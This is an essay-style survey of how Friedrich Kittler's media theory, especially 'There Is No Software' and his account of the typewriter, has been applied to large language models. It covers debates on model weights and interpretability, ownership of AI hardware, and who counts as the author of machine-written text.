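# Friedrich Kittler's media theory applied to artificial intelligence and large language models

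## What Kittler claimed about media, computers and the human subject

Friedrich Kittler (1943–2011) was a German literary scholar and media theorist. He held that the technologies a culture uses to record, transmit and process information set the conditions for what its members can write, think and be. Since his death, a few scholars have applied this view to artificial intelligence, mainly to large language models (LLMs), the neural networks that generate text in chatbots. Others have argued that it does not apply to AI.

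Kittler's family left East Germany in 1958. He studied and then taught in Freiburg for almost 25 years before taking up chairs in Bochum (1987) and at the Humboldt University in Berlin (1993), where his classes included programming in C, according to Monoskop's encyclopedia entry *Friedrich Kittler*. *Kittler and the Media* (Winthrop-Young, 2011), the first book-length introduction to him in English, divides his work into an early stage on literary texts, a middle stage on media technologies that began in the early 1980s and lasted about two decades, and a late stage on ancient Greek notation for numbers and music. Later writers who apply his ideas to AI draw mostly on the middle stage.

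### "Media determine our situation"

*Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* (Kittler, 1997), first published in German in 1986, begins with the statement that media determine our situation. Kittler uses "situation" in a military sense, which he explains through the German General Staff's situation conferences, where officers stood around maps and sand tables to work out where they were. He thinks someone at the centre of the army command with access to the files might still have been able to do this in 1941. By 1985, when he wrote the preface, information was moving from files into streams of numbers that passed between networked computers and that no one could read. Data once held in books, records and films was vanishing into boxes that, "as artificial intelligences, are bidding us farewell".

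Kittler rejected the assumption that people first exist with thoughts and purposes of their own, which media such as newspapers or television then influence. In his foreword to the English translation of Kittler's *Discourse Networks, 1800/1900* (1985), the literary scholar David Wellbery explains that people do not first have meanings and then look for a technology to express them, because technologies set the framework within which there can be such things as "meaning" and "man".

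Storage is the clearest example. In the introduction to *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter*, Kittler argues that until Edison presented the phonograph in 1877, Europe could preserve a stretch of time only as a text or a musical score. Speech had to be written in twenty-six letters, and whatever was neither letter nor note was lost. The alphabet therefore shaped the record of the past and also determined what could enter it. The Book of Exodus, for example, preserves the law given on Sinai, but it can preserve the thunder and the trumpet only as words.

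On this reading, media set conditions without determining particular outcomes, just as an alphabet does not decide which sentence anyone will write. But Kittler also makes a stronger claim in the preface, that the dominant information technologies control all understanding, which seems to leave no position from which to describe them. He turns to historical evidence to get around this problem. Writers between 1880 and 1920 saw the new machines arrive and recorded their shock in books, an older medium, so later readers can find traces of the change there and in blueprints and circuit diagrams.

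Kittler rejected the view of the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan that media are extensions of the human body. In a passage that Monoskop quotes, he wrote that media "are not pseudopods for extending the human body" but follow a logic of escalation, in which technologies compete to surpass one another. Fliethmann's *Introduction* (2011) to a journal issue on Kittler draws the same contrast with McLuhan. Views like this have earned Kittler the label of technological determinist. In the same issue, Winthrop-Young argues that critics wrongly reduce Kittler's theory to the claim that media are the condition of experience, though he grants that Kittler's taste for provocation is partly to blame.

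### The discourse network and the typewriter

Kittler used the term "discourse network" for the technologies and institutions through which a culture selects, stores and processes data. These include schools, universities and copyright law as well as machines. The German term, *Aufschreibesystem*, literally means a system for writing things down. Kittler borrowed it from Daniel Paul Schreber, a German judge who published a memoir of his own mental illness. In *Unpublished Preface to Discourse Networks*, Kittler (2016) explains that the term stands for the question of where, in whose name and for which addressee something gets put on paper.

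The book compares two such networks, which Kittler dates to 1800 and 1900. In Wellbery's summary, the German network of 1800 starts with children learning to read. The Bavarian school official Heinrich Stephani taught letters by their sounds, new books on education assigned the first lessons to mothers, and reading came to feel like listening to an inner voice. Schools also drilled pupils in a continuous, individual handwriting. Readers could then take a text as the trace of a particular soul, and Prussian law from 1794 recognised the author's copyright in it. On this account, teaching methods, laws and pens produced the author as an inner source of meaning whom readers should try to understand.

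Kittler concludes that the typewriter "unlinks hand, eye, and letter". He relies on a description by Angelo Beyerlen, the engineer who founded the first German typewriter business. *Modernism and the Writing Hand* (Connor, 1999), a conference paper, reproduces the description. Someone writing with a pen must watch the line as it forms, using the eye to guide every movement of the hand. When a typist briefly presses a key, a complete letter appears on the paper, away from the hands. The typewriter also changes writing from a continuous line into a series of signs selected from a finite stock, each identical every time and separated from the next by a space.

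In *Martin Heidegger, on the Hand and the Typewriter (1942-43)*, an excerpt from his lectures on Parmenides, Heidegger had already complained that the typewriter tears writing away from the hand and conceals the writer's character. Kittler accepts the observation but does not share the regret. He adds that the phonograph and film arrived in the same decades and took over sounds and sights, which readers of 1800 had been able to imagine only through words, and that literature was left with letters. Kittler cites the poet Stéphane Mallarmé, who held that literature is made only of the twenty-six letters. Writing in this network is no longer the outpouring of an author's soul. Wellbery calls the author a media specialist, who works with one medium among several.

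Kittler's main example is Friedrich Nietzsche, who bought a Danish typewriter in 1882, when he was half blind. Nietzsche typed in a letter that "our writing tools are also working on our thoughts", and Kittler held that his style moved from arguments to aphorisms and from rhetoric to something like telegrams. Hassan accepts this in *How Typing Transformed Nietzsche's Consciousness* and adds that Nietzsche produced four books between 1870 and 1881, then ten manuscripts in the seven years to 1888. The evidence is thin, because failing eyesight alone could push a writer towards short forms, and Nietzsche had published a book of aphorisms, *Human, All Too Human*, in 1878, before he owned a typewriter.

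Connor doubts the larger story as well. He argues that a keyboard can hardly have seemed alien to people who had played the piano for generations. In his view, typing does not amputate the hand, since it uses both hands and all the fingers, and office work became mechanical because of copying, whether by pen or by typewriter. He also thinks Kittler exaggerates how unified the old network was and how complete the new one was. These objections count against the idea that a whole culture changed at once around 1900, but not against the narrower point that typed text consists of standard signs, which Kittler carried into his work on computers.

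### The argument of "There Is No Software"

In *There is No Software*, an essay from the early 1990s, Kittler (1995) traces what happens inside a computer when a user types a command. His example is the word processor WordPerfect, running on an IBM personal computer under Microsoft DOS. The user types "WP", presses Enter, and the program starts. The name WP appears to have started the program by itself, and the manual encourages this impression by describing the program as an agent that commands the screen, the memory and the rest of the computer.

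WordPerfect can do nothing without DOS. DOS scans the keyboard input for a file name, finds the file, converts its relative addresses into absolute ones, loads it from disk into working memory and only then hands over control. DOS itself depends on the BIOS, a set of elementary input and output routines. The most basic of these, which let the computer start itself, have to be burned into the silicon, making them part of the hardware. Even they need a physical reset before a million idle transistors take on different electrical states. Below this level, commands with names like "call" and "return" are local operations on strings of signs, and the signs are voltage differences.

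Following programs down to the hardware, Kittler concludes that there is no software, except in the sense that computers are surrounded by everyday language, in which people need names, manuals, licences and things to sell. He denies that software exists as a faculty independent of any machine. In support, he cites Germany's high court, which reasoned in 1985 that no program runs without the corresponding charges in a circuit. He also notes that only Turing's imaginary computer has unlimited time and storage, while every real one has limits built into its code, which he calls part of the "price of programmability". His argument shows that programs depend on voltages to run, but not that they are nothing more than voltages, so it does not fully support the title "There Is No Software".

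The other half of the essay is about how each layer hides the one beneath it. The BIOS hides the details of the hardware from the programmer, DOS hides the BIOS, and WordPerfect hides DOS. Kittler compares the stack to the one-way functions of cryptography, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, because a user cannot work back from what appears on the screen to what the machine did. The concealment became complete when graphical interfaces hid the whole machine behind pictures and chip makers built in protection that keeps "untrusted" programs and users away from the core of the operating system.

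This is why he says that "we do not write anymore". A text on a computer exists in transistor cells less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, where nobody can see it, and its author does not know what the keystrokes set in motion. Unlike a pen or a printing press, the inscriptions on a chip can themselves read and write. Kittler suggests that the last historical act of writing took place in the early 1970s, when Intel's engineers drew the design of their first microprocessor, the 4004, by hand on some dozen square metres of blueprint paper. The chip had about two thousand transistors, and machines then shrank the drawing and wrote it into silicon. Later chips were too complex to draw by hand, so engineers turned to computer-aided design, in which the existing generation of chips works out the layout of the next. Engineers still decided what a new chip should do, so his claim must be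 that the marks on which all other writing now depends no longer came from a human hand.

### So-called Man and Turing's machine

Kittler usually wrote of "so-called Man" (*der sogenannte Mensch*), by which he meant the autonomous subject of humanist philosophy, who has an inner life, expresses it in language and uses tools to do so. He was following the French historian Michel Foucault, who described "man" as a recent figure of knowledge that might soon disappear. Kittler attributed this disappearance to machines. He argues in the introduction to *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* that around 1880 devices began to take over work of the nervous system, where earlier ones had replaced only muscles. To build them, researchers had to study eyes, ears and brains as physical apparatus and treat letters as elements with measurable frequencies. This split the speaking mind, which had looked like one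 thing, into physiology and information technology.

The computer completes the split because of the machine Alan Turing described in 1936, which has a paper strip divided into squares and a head that examines one square at a time. In Kittler's account, each square holds a sign or its absence, 1 or 0. Depending on what it finds and on its instructions, the head keeps, erases or writes a sign, then moves one square left or right or stays where it is. Turing showed that a single universal machine of this kind can do everything any other does, given a description of that other machine on its strip. For Kittler, Turing's machine is a typewriter reduced to its principle. It needs no typist, because the sign it has just read determines what it writes next.

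In 1950 Turing proposed the test now named after him, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a computer and has to tell which is which. Kittler points out that the judge sees only typescript, never handwriting, and writes that in this medium "so-called Man coincides with his simulation". Whenever the judge identifies the machine, it can improve its program by learning, so the game has no natural end. Kittler argues that humanists had recognised the mind by its writing, but the typewriter had turned writing into a sequence of standard signs, which a computer can process by rule. He concludes that consciousness can no longer serve as the quality that sets people above calculating machines. He also agrees with the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan that people, too, run on programs.

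That last step does not follow from Turing's mathematics. Turing proved that his universal machine can imitate any machine of the same type. It is widely accepted, but unproven, that the machine can also carry out every procedure a person could carry out by following rules. Neither claim shows that human thought consists of such procedures. Kittler later became more cautious. In "There Is No Software" he rejects the idea that nature as a whole is a Turing machine. In another English version of the essay, he imagines computers built on entirely different lines, in which some observers might recognise "the familiar face of man", and comments only "Maybe."

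### How a large language model works

An LLM also works on a finite stock of signs. A program first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that places the token in a space of many dimensions. The vectors pass through many layers of calculation. Each layer mixes in information from the surrounding tokens and multiplies the vectors by the model's weights, often many billions of numbers. The model then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "Media determine our", a model that has learned from texts about Kittler will give "situation" a high probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

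The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The training program runs the model on huge amounts of text, measures how much probability it gave to the token that followed, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, on ratings and on tasks with checkable results. No programmer chooses the individual weights, and no one can tell just by reading them why a model produced a given sentence, though interpretability researchers try to work this out. The calculations run on graphics processors and similar chips, which do vast numbers of multiplications in parallel. The chips' memory holds the weights as electrical states, and an operator can copy them as a file to other machines. Ordinary software called a harness usually prepares the model's input, runs tools such as web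 search and handles the output.

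## AI hardware and model weights: does "There Is No Software" still hold?

An LLM's weights partly fit the argument of "There Is No Software". They do nothing until chips store them as electrical states and multiply by them, just as WordPerfect did nothing without the layers below it. But nobody wrote the weights, whereas Kittler could follow WordPerfect down to the chip because engineers had written and documented every layer. Alex Reid's *there is no 'AI' software*, a campus lecture he published as a transcript in October 2026, extends Kittler's argument to AI data centres. David M. Berry's *Vector Theory*, a blog essay from February 2026, argues that Kittler's method fails on neural networks.

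### Data centres as a writing system

Reid, a professor of digital rhetoric, starts by asking what people mean by "the AI". Usually they mean the model, but commercial products wrap it in a software harness. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a train is running late. The harness sends the question to the model as tokens, along with the company's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and any related data. The model may return a structured request for a web search instead of an answer. The harness then runs the search, parses the result and feeds it back to the model, which calculates again. The answer passes through further software before it appears on the screen.

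Neither part could have done this alone, so it is hard to call either one the AI. Reid treats "model", "harness" and talk of an AI's agency as shorthand. Materially, he says, there are only machine states and the calculations that transform them. He takes from Kittler the idea that a computer's power depends on how well its hardware can house "something like a writing system", and he applies the phrase to data centres. Another English version of Kittler's essay has "some notation system", which makes it clearer that Kittler means writing in Turing's sense, where a machine reads a sign and replaces it with another. A data centre can be a writing system in this sense without having anything to express.

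Reid redescribes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, in the same way. AI companies present their systems' growing part in AI development as progress towards it, but Reid replies that "we might equally say that AI systems are calculating new machine states". This usefully removes the idea of a "self", since one arrangement of chips, code and weights computes the contents of another, and the old model can stay exactly as it was. But it also removes the idea of improvement. A pocket calculator enters a new machine state whenever someone presses a key, and a training run that ruins a model changes as many states as one that makes it better. Someone can judge the new state an improvement only by comparing the two models on tasks they care about, not by measuring voltages.

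Reid does consider such judgements. In what he calls "operational pragmatism", he studies how people come to accept the output of these computations as intelligent and act on it. He points out that intelligence need not be recognisable at every step between prompt and answer, and that nobody would look for it in the electricity that powers the chips.

### Weights that can be calculated but not read

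Berry grants that Kittler was right to dissolve software into hardware, but thinks that doing so no longer leads to anything readable. Kittler ended at voltage differences that stood for ones and zeros, which someone could in principle read. With weights, Berry writes, "there is nothing to read". The machine can calculate with them, but they are "asemantic", with no meaning of their own. Meaning comes from the positions of vectors relative to one another. A model places "justice" near "fairness", "law" and "revenge", and if those vectors moved, "justice" would move with them. In a well-known early system of word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a point close to "queen", although no programmer had entered that relation.

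Berry concludes that Kittler's method of following the signal through the hardware has lost its object: "In vector computation, there is no signal." He describes the change as a shift from inscription to distribution. A gramophone record is an inscription because each second of sound occupies its own stretch of groove, which a needle can play back. Training leaves no such track because every passage adjusts the same weights. A passage leaves only a change in the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, and in Berry's view no one can fully recover the original from that change. This goes a little too far, since LLMs can reproduce some often-repeated passages word for word. The contrast with the groove still holds to the extent that nobody can point to the stretch of the file where such a passage is stored.

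A single weight is enough to test the dispute. In a common 16-bit floating-point format, a chip holds the weight 0.5 as 0 01110 0000000000. The first bit, 0, makes the number positive. The next five bits are the binary number 14, from which the format subtracts 15 to get an exponent of −1. The last ten bits give the binary digits after "1.", which here are all zero. The value is 1.0 × 2⁻¹, or 0.5. Flipping the first bit would make it −0.5, and flipping the last would make it about 0.5005. Every bit is discrete, legible and physically present, as Kittler's argument requires. Berry's vector space is not continuous inside a real machine either, because sixteen bits allow only 65,536 patterns.

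But someone who knows that the weight is 0.5 knows almost nothing about what it does in the model. The chip multiplies one number in an incoming vector by 0.5 and adds the product to one number in an outgoing vector. Whether this helps the model close a bracket or choose a pronoun depends on all the other weights that produce the first number and use the second. By contrast, the computer stores the letter W in a WordPerfect file as 01010111, and a published table maps this pattern to W. Intel's manuals do the same for the instructions in a program. A weight's bit pattern can be looked up to get the number 0.5, but no published table lists what that number does in the model, and to this extent Berry's argument is sound.

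Reid and Berry disagree largely because they describe different levels. Reid describes physical operations and the route data takes through them, and at that level it is wrong to say that there is no signal. An engineer with enough patience could log every multiplication between the prompt and the answer. Berry is concerned with what the operations are about. Kittler's analysis of hardware never recovered that, even for a word processor, since you cannot tell from the voltages that store a W anything about the sentence it belongs to. The remaining dispute is over how much a media theory should explain. Kittler's approach, as Reid extends it, can describe the conditions under which a machine produces text at all, but Kittler's circuit diagrams cannot explain why it produces one sentence rather than another, because that depends on the weights.

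### The price of programmability

Berry also says that Kittler assumed computation to be discrete and, in principle, readable. The essay supports the claim about discreteness better than the claim about readability. Kittler wrote of word processing that "we simply do not know what our writing does," and he compared software to one-way functions for the same reason. He did think that the computers of his day depended on discreteness, but in the essay's closing pages he treats it as a defect.

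"There Is No Software" compares the digital computer with a combination lock. A lock has only a limited set of states, and nobody can rearrange its parts to make it behave like another machine. A digital computer can simulate the lock and much else because it consists of millions of near-identical switches that are electrically isolated from one another. This isolation makes the machine programmable, but it has two drawbacks. Programmers must first divide a continuous world into countable pieces, so the machine works on what the physicist Brosl Hasslacher, in a passage Kittler quotes, calls a "discrete and synthetic" image of the original problem. The switches also have few connections. If every element in a system can act on every other, the number of interactions grows with the square of the number of elements. The connections in a digital computer grow far more slowly, so it falls behind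 as problems get larger. Kittler, borrowing a phrase, calls this the price of programmability.

He then calls for "badly needed" machines that would avoid it. They would be highly connected and nonprogrammable, and would compute through the physical interactions of their own material. He adds that ordinary chips already contain vast numbers of such interactions, as electrons diffuse and tunnel between transistors, but engineers suppress them as noise.

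Mathematically, an LLM looks rather like the machine Kittler wanted. If a layer turns 4,000 numbers into another 4,000 and every input can affect every output, it needs 16 million weights, which is the square that Kittler had in mind. Nobody programs those weights in the usual sense. But the chips that do the multiplying are programmable, and they have all the limitations he associated with programmability. They round the weights to sixteen bits or fewer, fetch them from memory and multiply them in separate circuits. An LLM therefore simulates dense connection on hardware that lacks it. Kittler allowed for simulation but expected the choice of physical material to matter so much that programming such machines would have little to do with Turing's model. LLMs count against that expectation, because simulation on ordinary digital chips has achieved so much. They also count against a clean break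 between Berry's symbolic and vector regimes, since the vector regime runs on the symbolic one. Reid draws on the same passage when he remarks that these computations are not free and that AI companies meter them in tokens.

In *Media Ontology and Transcendental Instrumentality* (2019), the media philosopher Luciana Parisi takes inspiration from Kittler's claim that philosophy neglected the media it depends on, but she thinks he overlooks philosophers who had already started from media, such as Jacques Derrida with writing and Gilles Deleuze with cinema. She also objects that he reduces automated thinking to circuits that carry out functions efficiently, an account which "eliminates the unthinkable from its horizon". She locates the unthinkable inside logic itself. Turing showed that no general procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. In the hard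 cases one can only run it and wait. Parisi infers that computation is a kind of experiment that can lead to ends nobody set at the start, and that machine learning takes this further because outside data steers the calculation. One of her examples is *Cat or Human* (2013), an artwork by the duo Shinseungback Kimyonghun, in which software for detecting cat faces picks out human faces and software for detecting human faces picks out cats. She regards such misrecognitions as part of how machines reason and form their own categories.

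If Parisi is right about Turing, her point counts against both Berry and Kittler. Even when people can read every line of a program, no general method exists for predicting what it will do, so computers were opaque in this sense long before LLMs. Her argument explains less about LLMs themselves. A model performs a fixed number of operations to produce each token and then stops, so the halting problem doesn't explain why the result surprises people. Kittler also left more room for unpredictability than she gives him credit for, though he looked for it in the physics of noisy chips rather than in logic, as she does.

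### Reading the weights

Berry argues that the opacity of weights is "ontological". He means that better methods will not remove it, because the weights do not encode knowledge that anyone could decode. In his view, interpretability researchers impose symbols on a system that does not work with symbols, and they find isolated circuits.

Two months after his essay, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, reported a result that is difficult to reconcile with this. They worked on a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. A model's weights come in matrices, grids of numbers that turn one vector into another, and the researchers rewrote each matrix W as a sum of much simpler ones:

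W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one pattern in the incoming vector (v) and writes one pattern into the outgoing vector (u). There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this, so the researchers trained their decomposition to meet further conditions. Only a few terms should matter for any given text, and switching off the others should not change the model's output. They tested this by switching off whichever combinations of those other terms an adversarial search found most damaging.

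Many of the resulting parts had recognisable functions. One responded to certain forms of verbs like "is", and in combination with another it detected "it" followed by such a verb. The researchers traced how groups of parts select gendered possessive pronouns and close brackets. They then manually edited the part of the weights involved in predicting emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as intended. This edit is the best evidence against Berry. A researcher may mislabel a pattern, but an edit based on a wrong label will probably not have the expected effect.

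The model was tiny by commercial standards, and the team calls the edit a proof of concept. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) have since decomposed weights in Qwen-3-8B, a model more than a hundred times larger, and used them to trace how the model transforms meanings. This comes close to following a signal. Neither team recovered everything its model had learned, so Berry's complaint about isolated circuits still partly holds.

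He has a stronger case about a single weight, such as 0.5, taken alone. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a single weight can be understood by itself. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, had an LLM write a short rule describing those places, and checked the rule on fresh text. In two ordinary models, 0.4 and 1.5 per cent of the sampled weights passed. They also tested two models whose developers had forced about 98 or 99 per cent of the weights to zero during training. Among the remaining weights, 9.6 and 15 per cent passed, including one that mattered around words such as "called" and "shouted". Almost no weight in an ordinary model makes sense alone, but the share that does depends on how developers train the model, which would be odd if the barrier to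 understanding them were ontological.

This research does not restore Kittler's method as he practised it. The structure these researchers found appears in neither the voltages nor the user interface, and finding it took statistics and a great deal of computation. Berry also asks who gets to do the interpreting, since large AI companies study their own models. Cao and colleagues work at a university, so those companies are not the only ones doing this research, but outsiders can examine the internals of a model only if its developer releases the weights.

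### Who owns the chips and the weights

Berry's political argument starts from the media theorist McKenzie Wark's idea of a "vectoralist" class that profits from controlling the channels through which information moves. Berry argues that AI companies also control the space in which a machine calculates meaning. They choose the training text, which is mostly Western and in English, and that text determines which words end up close together. "Iranian" may land near "conflict" and "sanctions" without any engineer intending it. The companies also pay people, often where labour is cheapest, to rate the model's outputs, which rules out some of what it could say. Berry borrows Marx's distinction between an employer who takes over existing work as it is and one who transforms the work itself. AI companies do the first when they collect web pages for training and the second when they turn language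 into coordinates inside their models.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. This supports Berry's claim that ownership is concentrated, but he gets some of the owners wrong. In a note, he lists OpenAI and Anthropic alongside Google and Meta as owners of the vector infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic own their models' weights, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that they own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

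AI developers can switch hardware providers by copying their model weights to another company's chips. The weights still need a machine, as Kittler insisted, but they aren't tied to a particular one. Kittler gave hardware priority over software, which would suggest that the companies renting out the chips hold the stronger position, but developers' freedom to leave counts against that.

"There Is No Software" offers a partial theory of property. Kittler argued that Turing's proof had made ownership of algorithms meaningless, and that software companies insisted on it all the more, with licences, trademarks and dongles, the plugs that some programs needed in order to run. Concealment gave the companies something to sell. He also discussed an IBM measure called logical depth, which values a message by the work that its originator did and its receiver need not repeat. Kittler thought it could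 have replaced vague notions like originality and copyright if it were computable. The idea suits model weights well. Copying the file takes almost no work, and its value lies in the enormous computation that its holder need not repeat, which gives a company good reason to keep its weights secret.

"There Is No Software" does not explain why five companies own most of the chips. It describes engineers drawing a processor, but leaves out the workers who assemble it and the wages anyone earns. Kittler's broader concept, the discourse network, can include these workers because it covers institutions as well as machines. An account of AI in those terms could include the workers who rate a model's answers, much as his account of 1800 includes the mothers who taught children to read. It would show what their work contributes to the network, but not why it pays so badly or who keeps the profit.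 Berry has to draw on Marx to explain that.

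## Who writes when a language model writes?

In the early 1990s, Kittler remarked that no human being writes any more, and that everyone knows this but nobody says it. Hamel quotes him in *Der nächste Text*, a scholarly book on contemporary literature and digital media, and replies that writing still goes on. Kittler was thinking of the marks on a chip, which no human hand makes, but people who typed into WordPerfect still chose their own words. An LLM selects the words as well, so his remark is now closer to being literally true.

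### "There are no language models"

In 2023 Moritz Hiller, a media theorist in Weimar, published "Es gibt keine Sprachmodelle" ("There are no language models"), an essay named after Kittler's "Es gibt keine Software". Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's *Zu Gast bei der Leipziger Buchmesse* (2024), a podcast episode from the Leipzig Book Fair, includes a talk in which he gives three reasons for the claim. First, the models turn writing into more writing and do not process speech, so "writing model" would be a better name. Second, they model only the order in which signs follow one another, whereas writing also involves meaning, instruments and a body. Third, the name is marketing. Kittler had mocked the software industry's fairy tale of programs that grow friendlier and cleverer until they become human, and Hiller thinks the term "language model" continues it. Meanwhile, users can type into a chat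 window but have no say in the training data or the weights.

The marketing argument draws most on "There Is No Software", and it is the strongest. The argument about speech relies on the German word *Sprache*, which means both "speech" and "language". English speakers naturally call writing a form of language. Some newer models also process recorded speech directly. The argument about the order of signs fits the first stage of training but not the later ones, which reward more than probable wording. Hiller also says that the chat interface has no influence on the writing behind it. That is wrong if the interface includes the harness, as Reid's train example showed.

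Hiller does not deny that the machine writes. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, a medical journal published an article that listed ChatGPT as an author alongside a human. Hiller points out that nobody would list Microsoft Word as an author. For about two hundred years, readers have assumed that people write and that their instruments are passive. Hiller wants a term stronger than "cause" but weaker than "author", and he proposes the "subject of writing". He means a position, within an arrangement of people and equipment, that different things can occupy at different times.

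Around 1800 the human author seemed to be the sole subject of writing. Today people produce training data, program networks, write prompts and edit the output, which may then help train the next model. Hiller concludes that neither the human nor the machine now fills the position of subject alone, and that whatever does fill it still lacks a name. A machine can therefore share that position. But he refuses simply to swap the roles, because crediting the machine with consciousness and creativity and treating people as its instruments would leave the old division intact.

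For an installation at the same event, the artist Moritz Wehrmann and Ido Ramati, who studies typewriters and keyboards, took a keyboard apart and put its keys on long cables. About fifteen people each held two unmarked keys. After they had worked out their letters and agreed to coordinate, somebody pressed M, another letter, A, followed, and someone called out that they should write "Mama". As the host tells it, nobody had planned the word when the first letter appeared. When Wehrmann told them to write without talking, they produced strings like KWIEZNTSTSN. Hiller suggested that all writing may be pieced together like this and that its apparent unity is an illusion. Yet the group wrote a word only after somebody proposed one aloud, so the result depended on people who wanted to write something in particular.

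Wehrmann wondered afterwards whether people had always been something like LLMs. Hiller found this too easy because it only reverses the old assumption. Kittler had been more willing to accept that reversal, agreeing with Lacan that people, too, run on programs. Hiller holds instead that each period redefines "human" and "machine" through practices such as writing.

Hamel complains that debates about AI keep announcing the end of the author as genius, although scholars have long studied writing as a collaborative process. The complaint is relevant to Hiller, who told his host that people and media had always shared the work of writing. If he is right, LLMs cannot have ended lone authorship. They have changed what the equipment contributes, from the shape of the letters with a typewriter to the choice of words with an LLM.

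### Surfboards and horses

*Große Sprachmodelle. Machine Learning als Lese- und Schreibermöglichung*, a short 2024 journal article by Hannes Bajohr, starts from how people use LLMs. Bajohr is a literary scholar who also writes digital literature, and he and Hiller edited a volume on the subject of writing. *Quellcodekritik*, his collection with Krajewski, opens by adapting Kittler's best-known line to say that algorithms determine our situation.

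Bajohr is open to the idea that a machine might share in the subject of writing. He discusses LLMs as tools because people still mostly use them that way, and he puts reading before writing. Someone can ask a chatbot for an essay's main arguments before deciding whether to read it. This works well enough for social science articles and technical papers, but badly for a seminar by Lacan, most poetry, and everyday conversation that relies on what people leave unsaid.

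Engineers normally compress a message before sending it and expand it at the other end, because ordinary language is redundant and channels have limited capacity. Bajohr notices that office software can now do the opposite, because LLMs both write and summarise. The sender types a few keywords, a model expands them into a complete email, and the recipient's model shrinks the email back to keywords. The full prose exists only in transit, as an interface between machines. Bajohr finds something similar in OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, which adds detail to a user's prompt, mostly out of sight, before it makes the picture.

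Compression is an imperfect comparison because engineers design a codec, the pair of procedures that compresses and restores a signal, to return the original or something close to it, while an LLM isn't guaranteed to do so. If the sender types "Tues no, Thurs?", the model may add "I apologise for the inconvenience", and the recipient's summary may report that the sender is sorry. Neither person wrote the apology, but the recipient will attribute it to the sender. Anyone could read the full message in transit, unlike the streams of numbers that worried Kittler, but nobody needs to because the recipient gets a summary.

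Bajohr's novel *(Berlin, Miami)*, published in 2023, fits the idea of a tool less well. He took two open models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and trained them further on contemporary literature. To find out whether they could tell a story, he had them complete sentence after sentence, rather than asking for a novel in a single prompt, and interfered as little as possible. Their output included a vaguely described being called the "Kieferling" and a process of "diagonalisation" that afflicts Miami. When a thread that interested him was about to disappear, he brought it back, often with one word.

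To Bajohr, it seemed more as if the text itself wanted something and pushed in a certain direction than as if he were dealing with an agent. He compares the work to surfing and to riding, in which a rider's leg can urge a horse on or hold it in check. Calling a surfboard an agent would be as wrong as calling a horse a tool. He ends by suggesting that LLMs may be a third thing, for which people have yet to find a practice and a name.

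This is one writer's account of models that did little except continue a text. Someone who gives a newer model a task and finds it done an hour later may well feel that they have dealt with an agent. Bajohr also plays down his own part. He chose the models and the kind of books they learned from, decided when to step in, and published the result under his name. The phrase "a third thing" describes what the writing felt like but doesn't settle whose novel it is.

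*Beyond Epistemia* (2026), a preprint, proposes the term "techno-semiotic machine" for something that is neither a human mind nor an inert instrument. Like Kittler, it begins from the claim that alphabets, tables and archives reorganise what people can know, though it cites the philosopher Carlo Sini for this. On its account, an LLM reactivates genres, registers and patterns of argument that recur in earlier writing, rather than looking up finished statements or creating meaning from nothing. This is a reasonable description of what Bajohr's models did with contemporary fiction, but it doesn't identify a speaker.

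### "Who speaks?"

Four years before ChatGPT was released, Apprich's article *Secret Agents* (2018) applied Lacan's question "Who speaks?" to neural networks. Lacan had used it to analyse paranoia. Following Lacan, Apprich holds that people become subjects by entering a language they neither create nor master, so that something outside them constantly writes and speaks them. From Kittler he takes the claim that this outside consists of technical media. He therefore rejects the usual contrast between neural networks and older AI programs built on explicit rules. Both run on digital computers, which manipulate signs, and in his view the human subject depends on the same conditions.

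This view of the subject is posthuman because it does not begin with a self-contained human who then picks up language and tools. It relies on Lacan's distinction between the "I" in a sentence and whoever utters the sentence. In the email, for example, the "I" in "I apologise" refers to the sender, who never uttered the sentence. Apprich's argument implies that the two do not fully coincide even when people write their own emails, because they too use phrases that existed before them.

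That may be true, but even if language comes from outside, people can still mean a borrowed phrase or take it back. Apprich also wonders whether neural networks might develop a psychic apparatus of their own, and he points to components that let them retain earlier inputs for longer. This is weak evidence, because any computer can store inputs.

His evidence about labour is stronger. People labelled by hand the more than 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image recognition. ImageNet was once among the biggest employers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a platform named after an eighteenth-century chess automaton with a man hidden inside. Facebook's assistant M relied for a long time on employees who posed as chatbots. Apprich concludes that "we all are the secret agents of artificial intelligence". This is true of LLMs in the sense that text by millions of people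 shaped their weights. But it is little help to someone harmed by a generated text, because nobody can hold millions of people accountable for one false sentence.

### Typing, speech and the person who checks

In the preprint *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, Hua (2026) argues that a human must remain responsible, but the paper is mainly about the keyboard. Hua thinks the keyboard became the default in offices only because computers needed structured text. Now that AI can work from speech, Hua expects the keyboard to lose that status and survive in special uses, as handwriting has. Hua adopts Kittler's history of the typewriter and adds that AI is dissolving the discourse network that grew up around typing.

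Hua reports that speech recognition now gets fewer than three words in a hundred wrong, and that people speak at 125 to 175 words a minute but type at about 40. Hua also cites a randomised trial by Noy and Zhang in which workers with access to ChatGPT finished writing tasks 37 per cent faster and received 18 per cent higher ratings for quality. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that jobs for typists and word processors will fall by 36 per cent between 2024 and 2034. Hua infers that the main work will shift from composing text to checking it. In the preprint's middle scenario, keyboards stop being the default between 2035 and 2045.

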